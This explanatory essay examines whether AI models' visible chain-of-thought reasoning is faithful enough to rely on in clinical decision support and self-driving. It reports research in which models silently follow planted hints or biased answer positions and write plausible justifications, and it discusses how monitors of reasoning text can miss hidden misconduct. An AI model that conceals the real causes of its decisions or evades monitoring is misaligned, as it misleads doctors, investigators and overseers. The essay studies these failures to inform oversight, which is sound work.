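# Whether an AI system's visible reasoning should be trusted in medicine and self-driving

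## What visible reasoning is and where doctors and cars use it

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes in words before giving an answer or taking an action. The model produces text a fragment at a time, and each fragment can depend on all the text before it, so the written steps can affect the answer. The technique became popular because it often makes answers more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is told the two short sides of a right triangle, 5 cm and 12 cm, and asked to think step by step. Typically it writes out Pythagoras' theorem, calculates the third side as 13 cm and adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. Anyone who knows school geometry can check each line. Developers now offer the same kind of text as transparency in medicine and self-driving, where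 mistakes can injure people, and researchers disagree about how far doctors, vehicle engineers, accident investigators and regulators can rely on it.

Hospitals are piloting language models for paperwork, clinical decision support and teaching patients about their conditions. The most widespread medical use may be unsupervised. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points to patients who describe their symptoms to ChatGPT or Claude. Doctors can also put cases to a model. Suppose a family doctor types that a 67-year-old woman has had two days of painful urination, has no fever, has normal kidneys and takes the blood thinner warfarin, and asks which antibiotic to prescribe. The model writes that the symptoms fit a simple bladder infection, that co-trimoxazole would strengthen the warfarin and could cause bleeding, and that nitrofurantoin interacts with warfarin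 very little. It then recommends nitrofurantoin. The doctor's note is the input, the remarks about infection and bleeding are the reasoning text, and the choice of drug is the decision.

In self-driving, the AI system decides how the car will move. The driving models discussed here are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, write text about the scene and output a path for the car, usually as a row of points to pass through over the next few seconds. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) open *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* with a typical example. The model receives the camera view and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so the car will slow down, and then outputs a path on which the car slows. The models that they and other outside researchers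 have examined are research releases with published weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the findings may not apply to cars on sale.

### Which text the reader gets to see

Visible reasoning is the reasoning text that a person or a monitoring program can see. It can take three forms. The raw chain of thought is everything the model wrote before its answer. A provider's summary is a shorter version of that text, written by a program. An explanation in the reply gives reasons that the model writes for the reader, sometimes after the answer itself. In the antibiotic case, the raw text might contain a false start on a different drug and some confusion about the dose. The summary might omit both, and the reply might give two tidy sentences about warfarin.

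Most of the large commercial providers withhold the raw text of their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page covering its current Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. On Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent models, even the summary is off by default. Developers also cannot rely on asking for the reasoning in the reply, because several of these models may refuse requests that try to extract it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written around GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement in which the raw text is hidden and developers must opt in to receive a summary. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Google returns only the final output by default and adds "thought summaries" on request. Starting with Grok 4.7, according to xAI's *Model Capabilities*,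 developers can get an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they can pass back to the model to continue a conversation but cannot read.

The exceptions, which show their raw reasoning, are mostly models that anyone can download. DeepSeek's V4 models return the chain of thought itself in a field beside the answer, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI also allows access to the raw chain of thought in its downloadable gpt-oss models, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for the models it hosts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, from the o3 generation, gives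 safety as the reason.

These terms all apply to developers, who then choose what a doctor or patient sees. A hospital that builds on a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can therefore show its staff only a summary of the reasoning or an explanation written into the answer. This also limits what outsiders can study. Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 by instructing each model to write out its reasoning along with its prediction, so their results concern explanations written into answers, not the models' hidden reasoning, which might do better or worse. Researchers who run a driving model from its published weights, however, can read every word it generates and, more usefully, replace the words.

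### Faithful and plausible

Reasoning text is faithful when it correctly reports the factors that produced the decision, and plausible when a reader finds it convincing. In principle, it can easily be one without the other, because readers judge plausibility from the text alone, and the text contains no record of the computation behind it.

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further. Each written step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer. The conclusion should depend only on those steps. The text should include every critical factor, but it need not describe every internal calculation. They also list soundness, meaning that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, though they concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They illustrate unfaithfulness with a triangle problem that includes a false statement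 that the three sides sum to 32 cm. A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the figure came from, and the written reasoning will still look normal.

Nobody can test all of this at once, so researchers measure three narrower things. Much confusion comes from treating a result about one of them as a result about another.

Causal influence is how much the decision changes when the meaning of the reasoning text changes and everything else stays fixed. Manalu and colleagues measured it by feeding driving models an altered version of their own text, for example with "left" changed to "right", while keeping the camera images the same. They compared the new path with the original and subtracted the shift that a paraphrase produced, since any change of wording can shift the path slightly.

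Agreement means that the decision matches the text, whatever caused either. An observer can check it without any intervention by comparing the text with the path.

Disclosure means that the text mentions a factor known to have changed the decision. Researchers usually measure it with a hint test, in which they add a hint to the input, check whether it changes the answer, and look for any mention of it in the text. Afolabi and colleagues ran this test on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a line that named one option as correct, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely, then searched the explanations for any reference to it.

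In AutoVLA, one of the driving models that Manalu and colleagues examined, the text usually matches the car's path but has little influence on it. The text said the car would go left or right in 202 scenes, and the path went that way in 187 of them. But when the researchers changed the decision stated in the text, the path moved only about 8% as much as it did when they blanked the cameras, and two other ways of changing the text's meaning moved it by less than 1%. Presumably the images determine both the text and the path. A truck on the left, for example, might lead the model to write that it will go right and also to plan a path to the right, without the text having much effect on the path.

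A variation on the antibiotic case shows how visible reasoning can fail to disclose what influenced an answer. Suppose the doctor had ended her note with "I was thinking of nitrofurantoin", and the model would have named another drug without those words. If the visible reasoning mentions only warfarin and kidneys, it is consistent with the decision and every sentence in it may be true, but it leaves out the doctor's suggestion, which changed the answer.

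### How the text connects to the car's path

A driving model's design limits how much its text can explain. Some models generate the path after the text and can draw on it. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then, in the same sequence, outputs codes for small physical movements, so the text is part of the input to every movement. Alpamayo, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has two components. The first processes the images and writes a single sentence, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, such as a nudge to the right because a stopped truck blocks the left side. The second, the action expert, refines random noise into a path using the first component's stored internal state. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes that state as covering the images and the car's recent motion as well as the sentence. The action expert can therefore use the sentence, but the design doesn't force it to.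 NVIDIA tries to strengthen the connection through training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, to keep the reasoning consistent with the driving. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 model they tested had not been through such a stage, but its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, had.

Other models compute the path separately from the text. OmniDrive's planning component takes no input from the written reasoning, so deleting the text would not change the path. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments for that reason. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey of 130 methods, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the danger post-hoc rationalisation, where the words look like reasoning although a separate planner produced the action. ORION is harder to classify. It answers three rounds of questions,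 on the scene, the important objects and the driving decision, but its planner receives a compressed internal signal instead of the words (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*). Some of the text's meaning can reach the planner through that signal, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

Another group of models uses full written reasoning only in training, as what Tang and colleagues call a "training-time scaffold". To save time on the road, these models drive with shorter text, internal states that no person can read, or no intermediate step at all. In one comparison that Tang and colleagues cite, a model that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds, while OneVL, which keeps the intermediate stage as a handful of internal codes, took 4.46 seconds and scored slightly higher on the same planning benchmark. At 50 km/h a car covers about 91 metres in the longer time and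 62 in the shorter, so both models would be too slow to react to a child stepping off the kerb. AdaThinkDrive, another model in the survey, writes reasoning in some scenes and skips it in others. The need for faster reactions thus pushes developers to use less text, which may leave an investigator with nothing to read.

### Who reads it, and how fast

People already rely on such text. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,000 recent papers by how much they relied on the chain of thought. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 treated it as a means of interpreting the model in support of their main claims, as did 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems. These counts are uncertain because the groups are small and a language model did the sorting. About 3% of the 1,000 papers relied on the text for human oversight, for detecting deception or for claiming that a system is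 safe enough to deploy. A claim that a system is safe enough to deploy belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters because the same text can be useful to some readers and worthless to others.

The first kind of reader checks a decision before it takes effect. The doctor treating the bladder infection has perhaps a minute or two to do this, and much less in an emergency. She needs claims that she can test against the chart, a drug reference or her own knowledge, and a decision that follows from them. She can look up whether co-trimoxazole interacts with warfarin, even if the text misreports how the model arrived at the drug. Faithfulness therefore matters less to her than one might expect, though she has no protection against a factor that the text leaves out. Her main danger is over-reliance,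 which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A plausible text could make this more or less likely. Hardly anyone can check decisions this way in a moving car, because a passenger can't read a sentence about a pedestrian before the car has to brake.

An investigator reconstructing a failure has weeks or months, but needs much more from the visible reasoning. It must faithfully describe what caused the decision, and someone must have stored it at the time. Barez and colleagues imagine a car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car's stated reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted that reasoning would debug the wrong failure. An investigator with the model's weights can also rerun the scene, change the text or the images, and see how the car's path changes. A hospital investigating a hosted model has fewer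 options. It may have a summary, or an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the provider can open, along with whatever explanation the law requires.

A program that watches for danger signs can read all of the visible reasoning, and faster than any person. It might look for a sentence in which the model plans to ignore a red light or to alter a patient's record without authority. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a person or program can detect a given kind of misconduct by reading the visible reasoning. The text may omit a great deal and still be monitorable if the misconduct leaves a trace often enough and innocent text doesn't set off so many alarms that people start ignoring them. A drafted prescription can wait some seconds for a check, but in a car the program has to finish before the vehicle has travelled far along the new path, probably within a fraction of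 a second. What the program can read also depends on who runs it. Anthropic or OpenAI can run a monitor on the raw chain of thought, while a hospital that buys access to the same model can run one only on the summary, which may leave out the sentence that would have revealed the misconduct.

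## The case for relying on visible reasoning

Defenders of visible reasoning make two claims, and a hospital or carmaker could accept either without the other. The first is that the text gives an expert an argument she can check without knowing what happened inside the model. The second, made mainly by AI safety researchers, is that people can find signs of misconduct in the text even if it omits a lot.

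### Checking an argument without knowing its origin

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. The author may have guessed the result years earlier, but the proof's validity depends only on its steps. The triangle calculation can be checked in the same way, even if the model had memorised the answer.

On this view, a doctor can check a model's reasoning by comparing the findings it cites with the patient's record and the rules it cites with the guidelines. Barez and colleagues argue against relying on the text alone, but they describe a hypothetical case that supports this view. In it, a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it still helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. American law on clinical software rests on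 a similar idea, since it includes a test of whether a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

Suppose a model advises a doctor on the dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, for an 82-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. It writes that the American prescribing label halves the dose to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more (a sign of poor kidney function). It says the man meets only the age condition and recommends the full 5 mg, but his chart gives his weight as 58 kg. The doctor can find the mistake in seconds because the model listed the three numbers to check. If it had only recommended 5 mg, she would have had no reasoning to compare with the chart. She could just as easily catch an error in logic, such as the model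 listing his age and weight correctly but still recommending the full dose.

Now suppose the man weighs 75 kg and has normal creatinine. The model correctly counts one condition out of three and recommends 5 mg. Every line is true, and the conclusion follows from the rule. But he also takes carbamazepine for epilepsy. That drug lowers blood levels of apixaban, which could leave him at risk of a stroke, and the same label advises against combining the two. The model's reasoning never mentions carbamazepine, so the doctor would have to check his medication list to find the problem.

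Unlike a valid proof, a clinical argument can be overturned by facts about the patient that it leaves out, so nobody can confirm it from the text alone. To rule out an omission, the doctor must go through the chart as though the model had written nothing, which takes up much of the time the text should have saved. A fixed format would help somewhat. If the hospital requires a line on every current medicine, a missing line is easy to spot, but someone has to think of each category in advance.

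Checking a model's visible reasoning can also raise false alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates a triangle's longest side as 16 cm, then uses the correct length of 13 cm to calculate the perimeter without noting the change. A reader who stopped at the error would reject a correct answer.

A doctor can also learn little about a model's next decision from a good argument for this one. The model that copied its diagnosis from similar training cases may fail on a patient who resembles those cases but has a different disease, and its textbook explanation could be just as convincing. A doctor who relies on checking therefore has to check every time, even after a run of good explanations. Researchers have tested whether radiologists catch more errors with such text in front of them.

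### What developers claim for the text

Developers often claim that visible reasoning makes a system more transparent, as well as giving users an argument to check. Barez and colleagues describe a typical medical system that takes a slice of a chest CT scan, estimates the likelihood of lung cancer and writes out steps to explain the estimate. Developers call such systems more transparent because the steps follow clinical guidelines and expert knowledge. The title of one paper presents a system called Chain of Diagnosis as a move "towards an interpretable medical agent". Steps that follow the guidelines are easier to check, since a radiologist can look for the nodule that the text describes. But a model could write a textbook account of the nodule and still have based its estimate on something else in the image.

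NVIDIA makes the boldest claims for visible reasoning in self-driving. When it launched the Alpamayo models in January, NVIDIA (2026) described their reasoning as "showing the logic behind each decision" and called explainability critical to trust and safety. NVIDIA (2026) announced the larger Alpamayo 2 Super in June and claimed that it "provides the interpretability needed for safety validation and regulatory collaboration". Both statements come from press releases, and neither release reports a test of whether the reasoning is faithful.

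The company's technical paper, *Alpamayo-R1*, makes a more careful case. The benefits it lists for written reasoning include readable reasons for decisions and the potential for safety checks while the car is driving. It also criticises earlier driving datasets, whose explanations were often vague (the car "should be cautious") or cited superficial causes such as sunny weather. Some explanations referred to events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. NVIDIA responded with a set of 700,000 video clips with text that links each driving decision to causes visible beforehand. In one example, a car waits at an all-way stop because a black SUV and a white pickup are already in the intersection, an explanation that an engineer can compare with the video. The paper concedes that a model trained only to imitate such examples may cite causes that aren't in the scene or write text that contradicts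 its path.

*EMMA* (2024) describes a Waymo research model of the same name that treats driving tasks as questions about images and writes all its outputs as plain text, including the objects it detects and the path it plans. In principle, an engineer could compare the model's stated reasons with its list of objects and see whether a pedestrian is missing from either. The paper's conclusion presents chain-of-thought as a way to use the reasoning ability of Gemini, the language model behind EMMA, and justifies it by driving performance rather than transparency.

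The value of these claims depends on how the text is used. For debugging, the text can help even when it is unfaithful, if engineers treat it as a lead to test. If a car brakes on an empty road and the text mentions a pedestrian, an engineer can look for whatever resembles one, edit it out of the image and run the scene again. If the lead is wrong, she loses an afternoon. The misclassified cyclist that Barez and colleagues describe becomes dangerous only when engineers skip this test. Tang and colleagues add that text can be compared with traffic rules and offered to passengers as an explanation. They also note that a serious mistake in words may not be serious in driving. Confusing a rubbish bin with a stalled car is a large error in language, but a driver has to steer around both.

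Software could also compare a car's written reasoning with its planned path and raise an alarm when they conflict. If the car writes "stop" but plans to keep going, at least one of the two is wrong. A match is less informative, because one misread image can make both wrong in the same way.

Visible reasoning can also help people contest a decision. If a model advises against a scan because a patient has no family history of cancer, but her mother died of it, the patient can point out the error. This works even if family history played no part in the model's computation, as long as the hospital agrees to be held to the stated reasons. Court appeals work in much the same way, since they challenge the reasons given in the judgment, regardless of what else the judge was thinking.

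Using visible reasoning to investigate incidents is harder to support on these grounds, because an argument that only could have justified the decision may mislead the investigator. In driving, the reasoning may also come from a different model than the one in the car. NVIDIA's January announcement describes the Alpamayo models as teachers, from which carmakers can build smaller models to run in vehicles. The teacher's text can't explain a path that the smaller model chose, so an investigator would need text from the smaller model, which may not have produced any. Producing text in the car need not be too slow. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on the road and reports a delay of 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

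### Human experts also rationalise

Defenders of visible reasoning reply that people, too, may misreport the causes of their decisions. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own choices. A shopper may explain her choice by listing a product's merits when a small cue in her surroundings swayed her. A radiologist may write that a shadow's ragged edge suggested cancer when she recognised the cancer at a glance and noticed the edge afterwards. Hospitals still accept her report, so holding a model to a stricter standard may seem unfair.

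Barez and colleagues think the stricter standard is fair. One of their three reasons is that in critical fields, other people can check a person's account against evidence such as official documents and licences, while users often accept a chain of thought as it stands. That difference depends largely on how institutions behave, and a hospital could change it by routinely checking a model's reasons against the chart. The hospital could also rerun a case a hundred times with one fact altered, which nobody can do with a doctor. Asking the model to explain itself again would help much less, because the new explanation would be just as uncertain.

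They also argue that training can separate a model's words from its internal computation, deliberately or by accident, and that people don't normally undergo anything similar. A doctor who writes her notes with a lawsuit in mind is a partial exception, but the pressure on her is weak compared with many rounds of automated optimisation. Finally, they point out that law and morality forbid arbitrary inspection of people's thoughts, whereas researchers may examine a model's internal states. Faithful text is therefore at least a feasible goal. However, a hospital that rents a hosted model gains little from this, because only the provider can examine those states.

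The case for caution is stronger for models than for doctors, because one radiologist's blind spot affects her own patients, while a fault in a popular model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it. The comparison with doctors is a good argument for treating a model's visible reasoning like a colleague's opinion and checking it against the patient's records. Hospitals investigating a death also look beyond the doctor's own account of her reasoning.

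### The text as a warning signal

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that a chain of thought represents only part of a model's reasoning, but think monitoring it can still add a layer of safety. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They suggest that when an automated monitor flags something suspicious, software can block the action or substitute a safer one, or a person can take a closer look. Models have sometimes made their intentions easy to spot by writing "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" before misbehaving.

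Training helps explain why a model would write such a thing. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers, without grading the text that comes before, so the raw chain of thought is under less pressure to look good than the reply is. An explanation that an ordinary model writes on request is under that pressure, according to Korbak and colleagues, because training has shaped it to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the model says to users. Hospitals often see only that kind of explanation.

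The core of Korbak and colleagues' case is the necessity argument. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each fragment of text upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can't return to the bottom in the same pass, so to use it there the model has to write something down and read it back as input. Any calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass must therefore go through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. Korbak and colleagues describe the text used this way as the model's working memory. They expect people to be able to read it by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary senses.

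Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind and his colleagues tested the idea on Gemini models in 2025. They distinguished between text that rationalises an answer the model has already reached and text that carries out the computation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer, and planted a cue pointing to a wrong option. In the simple version, the wrong answer appeared openly in the data around the question. In the complex version, the model had to apply a rule, typically some arithmetic, to work out which option the cue meant. If the necessity argument is right, models can follow the simple cue silently but have to write out their working to follow the complex one.

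The results mostly fit this argument. With the simple cue, GPT-5.5 chose the planted answer without mentioning the cue 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no cue. With complex cues, the difference was about 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex cues but almost always disclosed them. Qwen3.5-122B had the largest undisclosed effect with complex cues, at 17 points, though its complex cue was of a different type from the other models'. The experiment can't show whether models failed to work out the complex cues or became less willing to follow them once they had to reason openly. The distinction might not matter to a hospital, since in either case the model rarely followed the cue without disclosing it.

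The argument from necessity implies only that some of a model's reasoning will appear in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer) as separate parts of monitorability. Necessity supports partial coverage, but it doesn't prevent a model from using words in a private sense, and Korbak and colleagues concede that harmless reasoning might appear while the incriminating part stays hidden. An alarm from a monitor is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. How often monitors catch misconduct has to be measured.

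### Which decisions are hard enough

The necessity argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and models can do many tasks without it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an earlier Anthropic study, researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and not at all for others. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers clinical knowledge among many other subjects, models did almost as well when they answered directly, unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

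Much everyday medicine probably resembles the questions without an equals sign. To choose nitrofurantoin for the woman on warfarin, a model needs to recall which antibiotics treat a bladder infection and which of them interact with warfarin, and it may well be able to do that in one pass. The model might still use its written reasoning to make the choice, even if it doesn't need to, but it could also choose without it.

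Dosing by kidney function is more likely to need written steps. For the 82-year-old man who weighs 58 kg, with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the standard estimate of how fast his kidneys clear the blood is (140 − 82) × 58 ÷ (72 × 1.2), or about 39 millilitres a minute. Patients with a value between 15 and 50 take half the usual dose of edoxaban, another drug that prevents clots. To get this right, a model has to subtract, multiply, divide and compare the result with a threshold. Reconstructing the order of events from forty conflicting hospital notes might need written steps too.

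Even here, whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured necessity as the accuracy a model gains when it can write out its reasoning instead of answering at once. Most models needed the text to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from it. Several logic puzzles showed the reverse, with most models solving them at once and a few needing the text badly. A hospital that upgrades to a stronger model could therefore lose the protection that comes from the model needing the text, without any visible change in the text itself. The models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to, which is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could remove this habit.

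There is little evidence that driving models need to write out their reasoning. NVIDIA had small versions of Alpamayo each propose six paths for the next six seconds, then measured the average distance between the best path and the one the human driver took. The version that wrote reasons had an error of 0.79 metres on ordinary test scenes and 0.87 on difficult ones, compared with 0.83 and 0.99 for a version that produced only paths. The text helped more on difficult scenes, as the argument predicts, but the path-only version still came almost as close to the human's path. A third version, which named a manoeuvre without giving reasons, had an error of 0.93 metres on the difficult scenes, about halfway between the other two. Because NVIDIA trained the versions separately, some of the gain may come from training with the text rather than from writing it while driving.

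Alpamayo's design weakens the argument further. The action expert, which does not have to use the written sentence at all, refines the path over ten rounds by default. Each round builds on the last without using words, so a long calculation can happen outside the written reasoning. A routine lane change probably needs no written steps, and neither does emergency braking, where a mistake could kill someone. Working out who goes first at a crowded all-way stop is more likely to need them.

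The kind of failure matters as much as the difficulty of the task. Korbak and colleagues focus on sabotage and other misconduct that takes planning, and they admit that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. A hospital agent that falsified discharge records over several days to meet a target would probably have to write down some of its plan. Overlooking a tumour or taking a patient's pain less seriously because of her race takes no planning, and doctors have more reason to worry about these failures.

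Training a model to write more readable reasoning may also make that reasoning less useful as a warning signal. NVIDIA uses another AI model to score Alpamayo-R1's reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text, rewards high scores in training, and reports that this raised the quality of the reasoning by 45%. Better reasoning text could help an engineer who checks its claims against the video, but Korbak and colleagues warn that such direct pressure on the text may make it a less faithful guide to how the model decides. They even hesitate to recommend showing users the chain of thought, because developers might then train it to look safe. To get both a warning signal and a readable account, a developer could keep this training pressure off the raw text and have the model write a separate explanation for the doctor or engineer to check.

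## The case against relying on visible reasoning

Some critics think that visible reasoning fails as an explanation and that developers should stop presenting it as one. They ask for better explanations, or for simpler models that need none. Others doubt that explanations matter much at all. They think a hospital or transport authority should judge a system by how often it is right, regardless of the reasoning it writes, so they ask for better testing.

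### Where the doubt began

The concern about visible reasoning goes back to two experiments from 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one in which Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Both models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options without mentioning the letters.

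In the other experiment, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written steps affected its answer. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's written working and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%.

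Cutting the reasoning text short changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, where the text clearly mattered, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model had apparently settled most of the science answers before it wrote anything. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, but it can go wrong in more ways. They also found that larger models relied on the text less on most tasks, possibly because they could do the tasks without it.

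The percentages are dated because their model wrote about four sentences per question, and current models often write far more. Researchers still use variations on the method. In one, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), they make a model unlearn a single reasoning step and check whether its prediction changes.

### What an explanation would have to do

Barez and colleagues built a general argument from such findings, using their four conditions for a faithful explanation. Suppose a model correctly recommends the lower dose of apixaban for the 82-year-old man who weighs 58 kg. If the written reasoning has causal relevance, changing the weight in it to 75 kg would change the dose. The reasoning would lack causal dependence if the dose came from a figure the model copied from an old prescription. It would be incomplete if it left out a critical factor, and unsound if the model misapplied the label's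 rule.

Barez and colleagues treat all four conditions as necessary, but requiring soundness seems too strict, because an accident investigator most wants to find an accurate record of bad reasoning. The other three conditions are enough to support their case.

They describe three ways in which models fail. The most serious is bias-driven rationalisation, where something in the input decides the answer and the model writes an unrelated justification. Turpin's experiment is one example. In another, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4. The researchers traced its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to the hinted answer. A doctor reading such a derivation would have no reason to suspect it, though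 someone who could rerun the case without the hint would see the answer change.

Silent error correction is easier to spot. The model makes a mistake in the text and then continues as if it hadn't, as with the triangle whose longest side changed from 16 cm to 13 cm. Barez and colleagues think such text is still partly useful, since the answer is right and readers can see the inconsistency.

Latent shortcuts don't appear in a model's visible reasoning. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which stored the approximate sum of a number near 36 and one near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues call this kind of text "lossy, not false" and consider it usable after validation. But an outsider can detect the omission only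 by examining the model's internal states, which a hospital using a hosted model can't do.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied to an earlier version of the argument, saying that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but answer that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Their answer is persuasive for a safety case that depends on the visible reasoning being complete, but less so for a doctor who treats it as a list of claims to check, because she wants to know how often, and on which kinds of question, the model leaves something out. The experiments by Dhoot and colleagues showed that this rate also varies a great deal between models.

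The imagined car that mistook a cyclist for a static sign shows how much a single omission can matter. An engineer who read that there were no obstacles ahead would probably conclude that the system never detected the cyclist, and might spend weeks on the cameras or the detection software when the fault was in classification. The sentence might accurately describe what the planner had to work with, if the planner ignored roadside signs, but it would still be incomplete because it omitted the critical factor, the wrong label. A stored list of every object and its label would have shown the engineer the fault at once. Because the example is hypothetical, the experiments on real driving models are better evidence of how often the text does not match the path.

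### Parallel computation and sequential prose

Barez and colleagues also argue that visible reasoning can be unfaithful partly because a transformer runs many computations in parallel, while prose presents steps one at a time. When a model divides 24 by 3, some of its components may retrieve the memorised answer, others may match the problem to part of the eight times table, and others may carry out the division. The model then writes a single account, perhaps of long division, which at best describes one of the several processes that contributed to the answer.

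If researchers block one of these processes, another may take over, which they call the Hydra effect. Barez and colleagues use this to explain why deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged, and they count such a step as causally irrelevant. That conclusion seems premature, because the step may have contributed to the original answer, with another process taking over only after the deletion. Similarly, a hospital's lights stay on in a power cut because a generator starts, but the mains were powering them until then. The test can also overstate a step's influence. As Barez and colleagues concede, edited reasoning may be so unlike anything the model would normally write that the answer changes for that reason alone.

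Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from the extra computation it allows, regardless of what the words mean. Lanham and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when they replaced their model's reasoning with rows of dots, which suggested that the content of the reasoning mattered. Later studies got different results from models trained for the purpose. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that dots let some models solve problems they had previously failed, and Kaya Stechly and colleagues found that models trained on random or corrupted steps could perform about as well as models trained on correct ones. A doctor could therefore, in principle, read flawless reasoning steps that helped the model only by giving it more computation.

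It is uncertain how far this applies to the models in hospitals. Much of the evidence for parallel processing comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, and Barez and colleagues admit that it may not carry over perfectly to larger ones. Parallel computation also doesn't by itself make a model's visible reasoning unfaithful, since Barez and colleagues don't require the text to report every calculation. The minutes of a hospital committee can likewise give the true reasons for a decision without recording every conversation in the corridor. But nobody can tell from the visible reasoning alone whether it gives the model's true reasons.

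Barez and colleagues consider chain of thought useful for communication and monitoring, and they don't want developers to abandon it. They ask developers not to treat it as sufficient evidence of how a model decides, to test its faithfulness, and to publish the results beside any claim that it makes a system interpretable. By that standard, NVIDIA should have published such tests alongside its claims for Alpamayo. Barez and colleagues also worry that developers might use their argument to disclaim responsibility for misleading reasoning, on the grounds that everyone knows it is unreliable. They answer that a well-known risk is foreseeable, so developers have a duty to deal with it.

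### How many researchers rely on the text

For their count, Barez and colleagues took the 1,000 most recent papers that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract, which dated from April 2024 to June 2025. They gave GPT-4o excerpts from each paper and asked it to choose one of five levels. Papers at the lowest level don't mention interpretability. Those at the second use the word only as decoration, and those at the third show the chain of thought to people as an explanation but build nothing on it. At the two highest levels, a method or a safety claim depends on the chain of thought being faithful. As a test, the instructions had GPT-4o consider which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that the chain of thought doesn't reflect the model's computation.

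GPT-4o put 21.7% of the papers in the top two levels, with higher shares in medicine and autonomous systems. In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published an earlier version of the paper that covered the same period and gave different figures.

| | July 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | The paper calls the text interpretable and builds its system on it | A method or safety claim would fail if the text were unfaithful |
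| All papers | 244 of 1,000 (24%) | 217 of 1,000 (22%) |
| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
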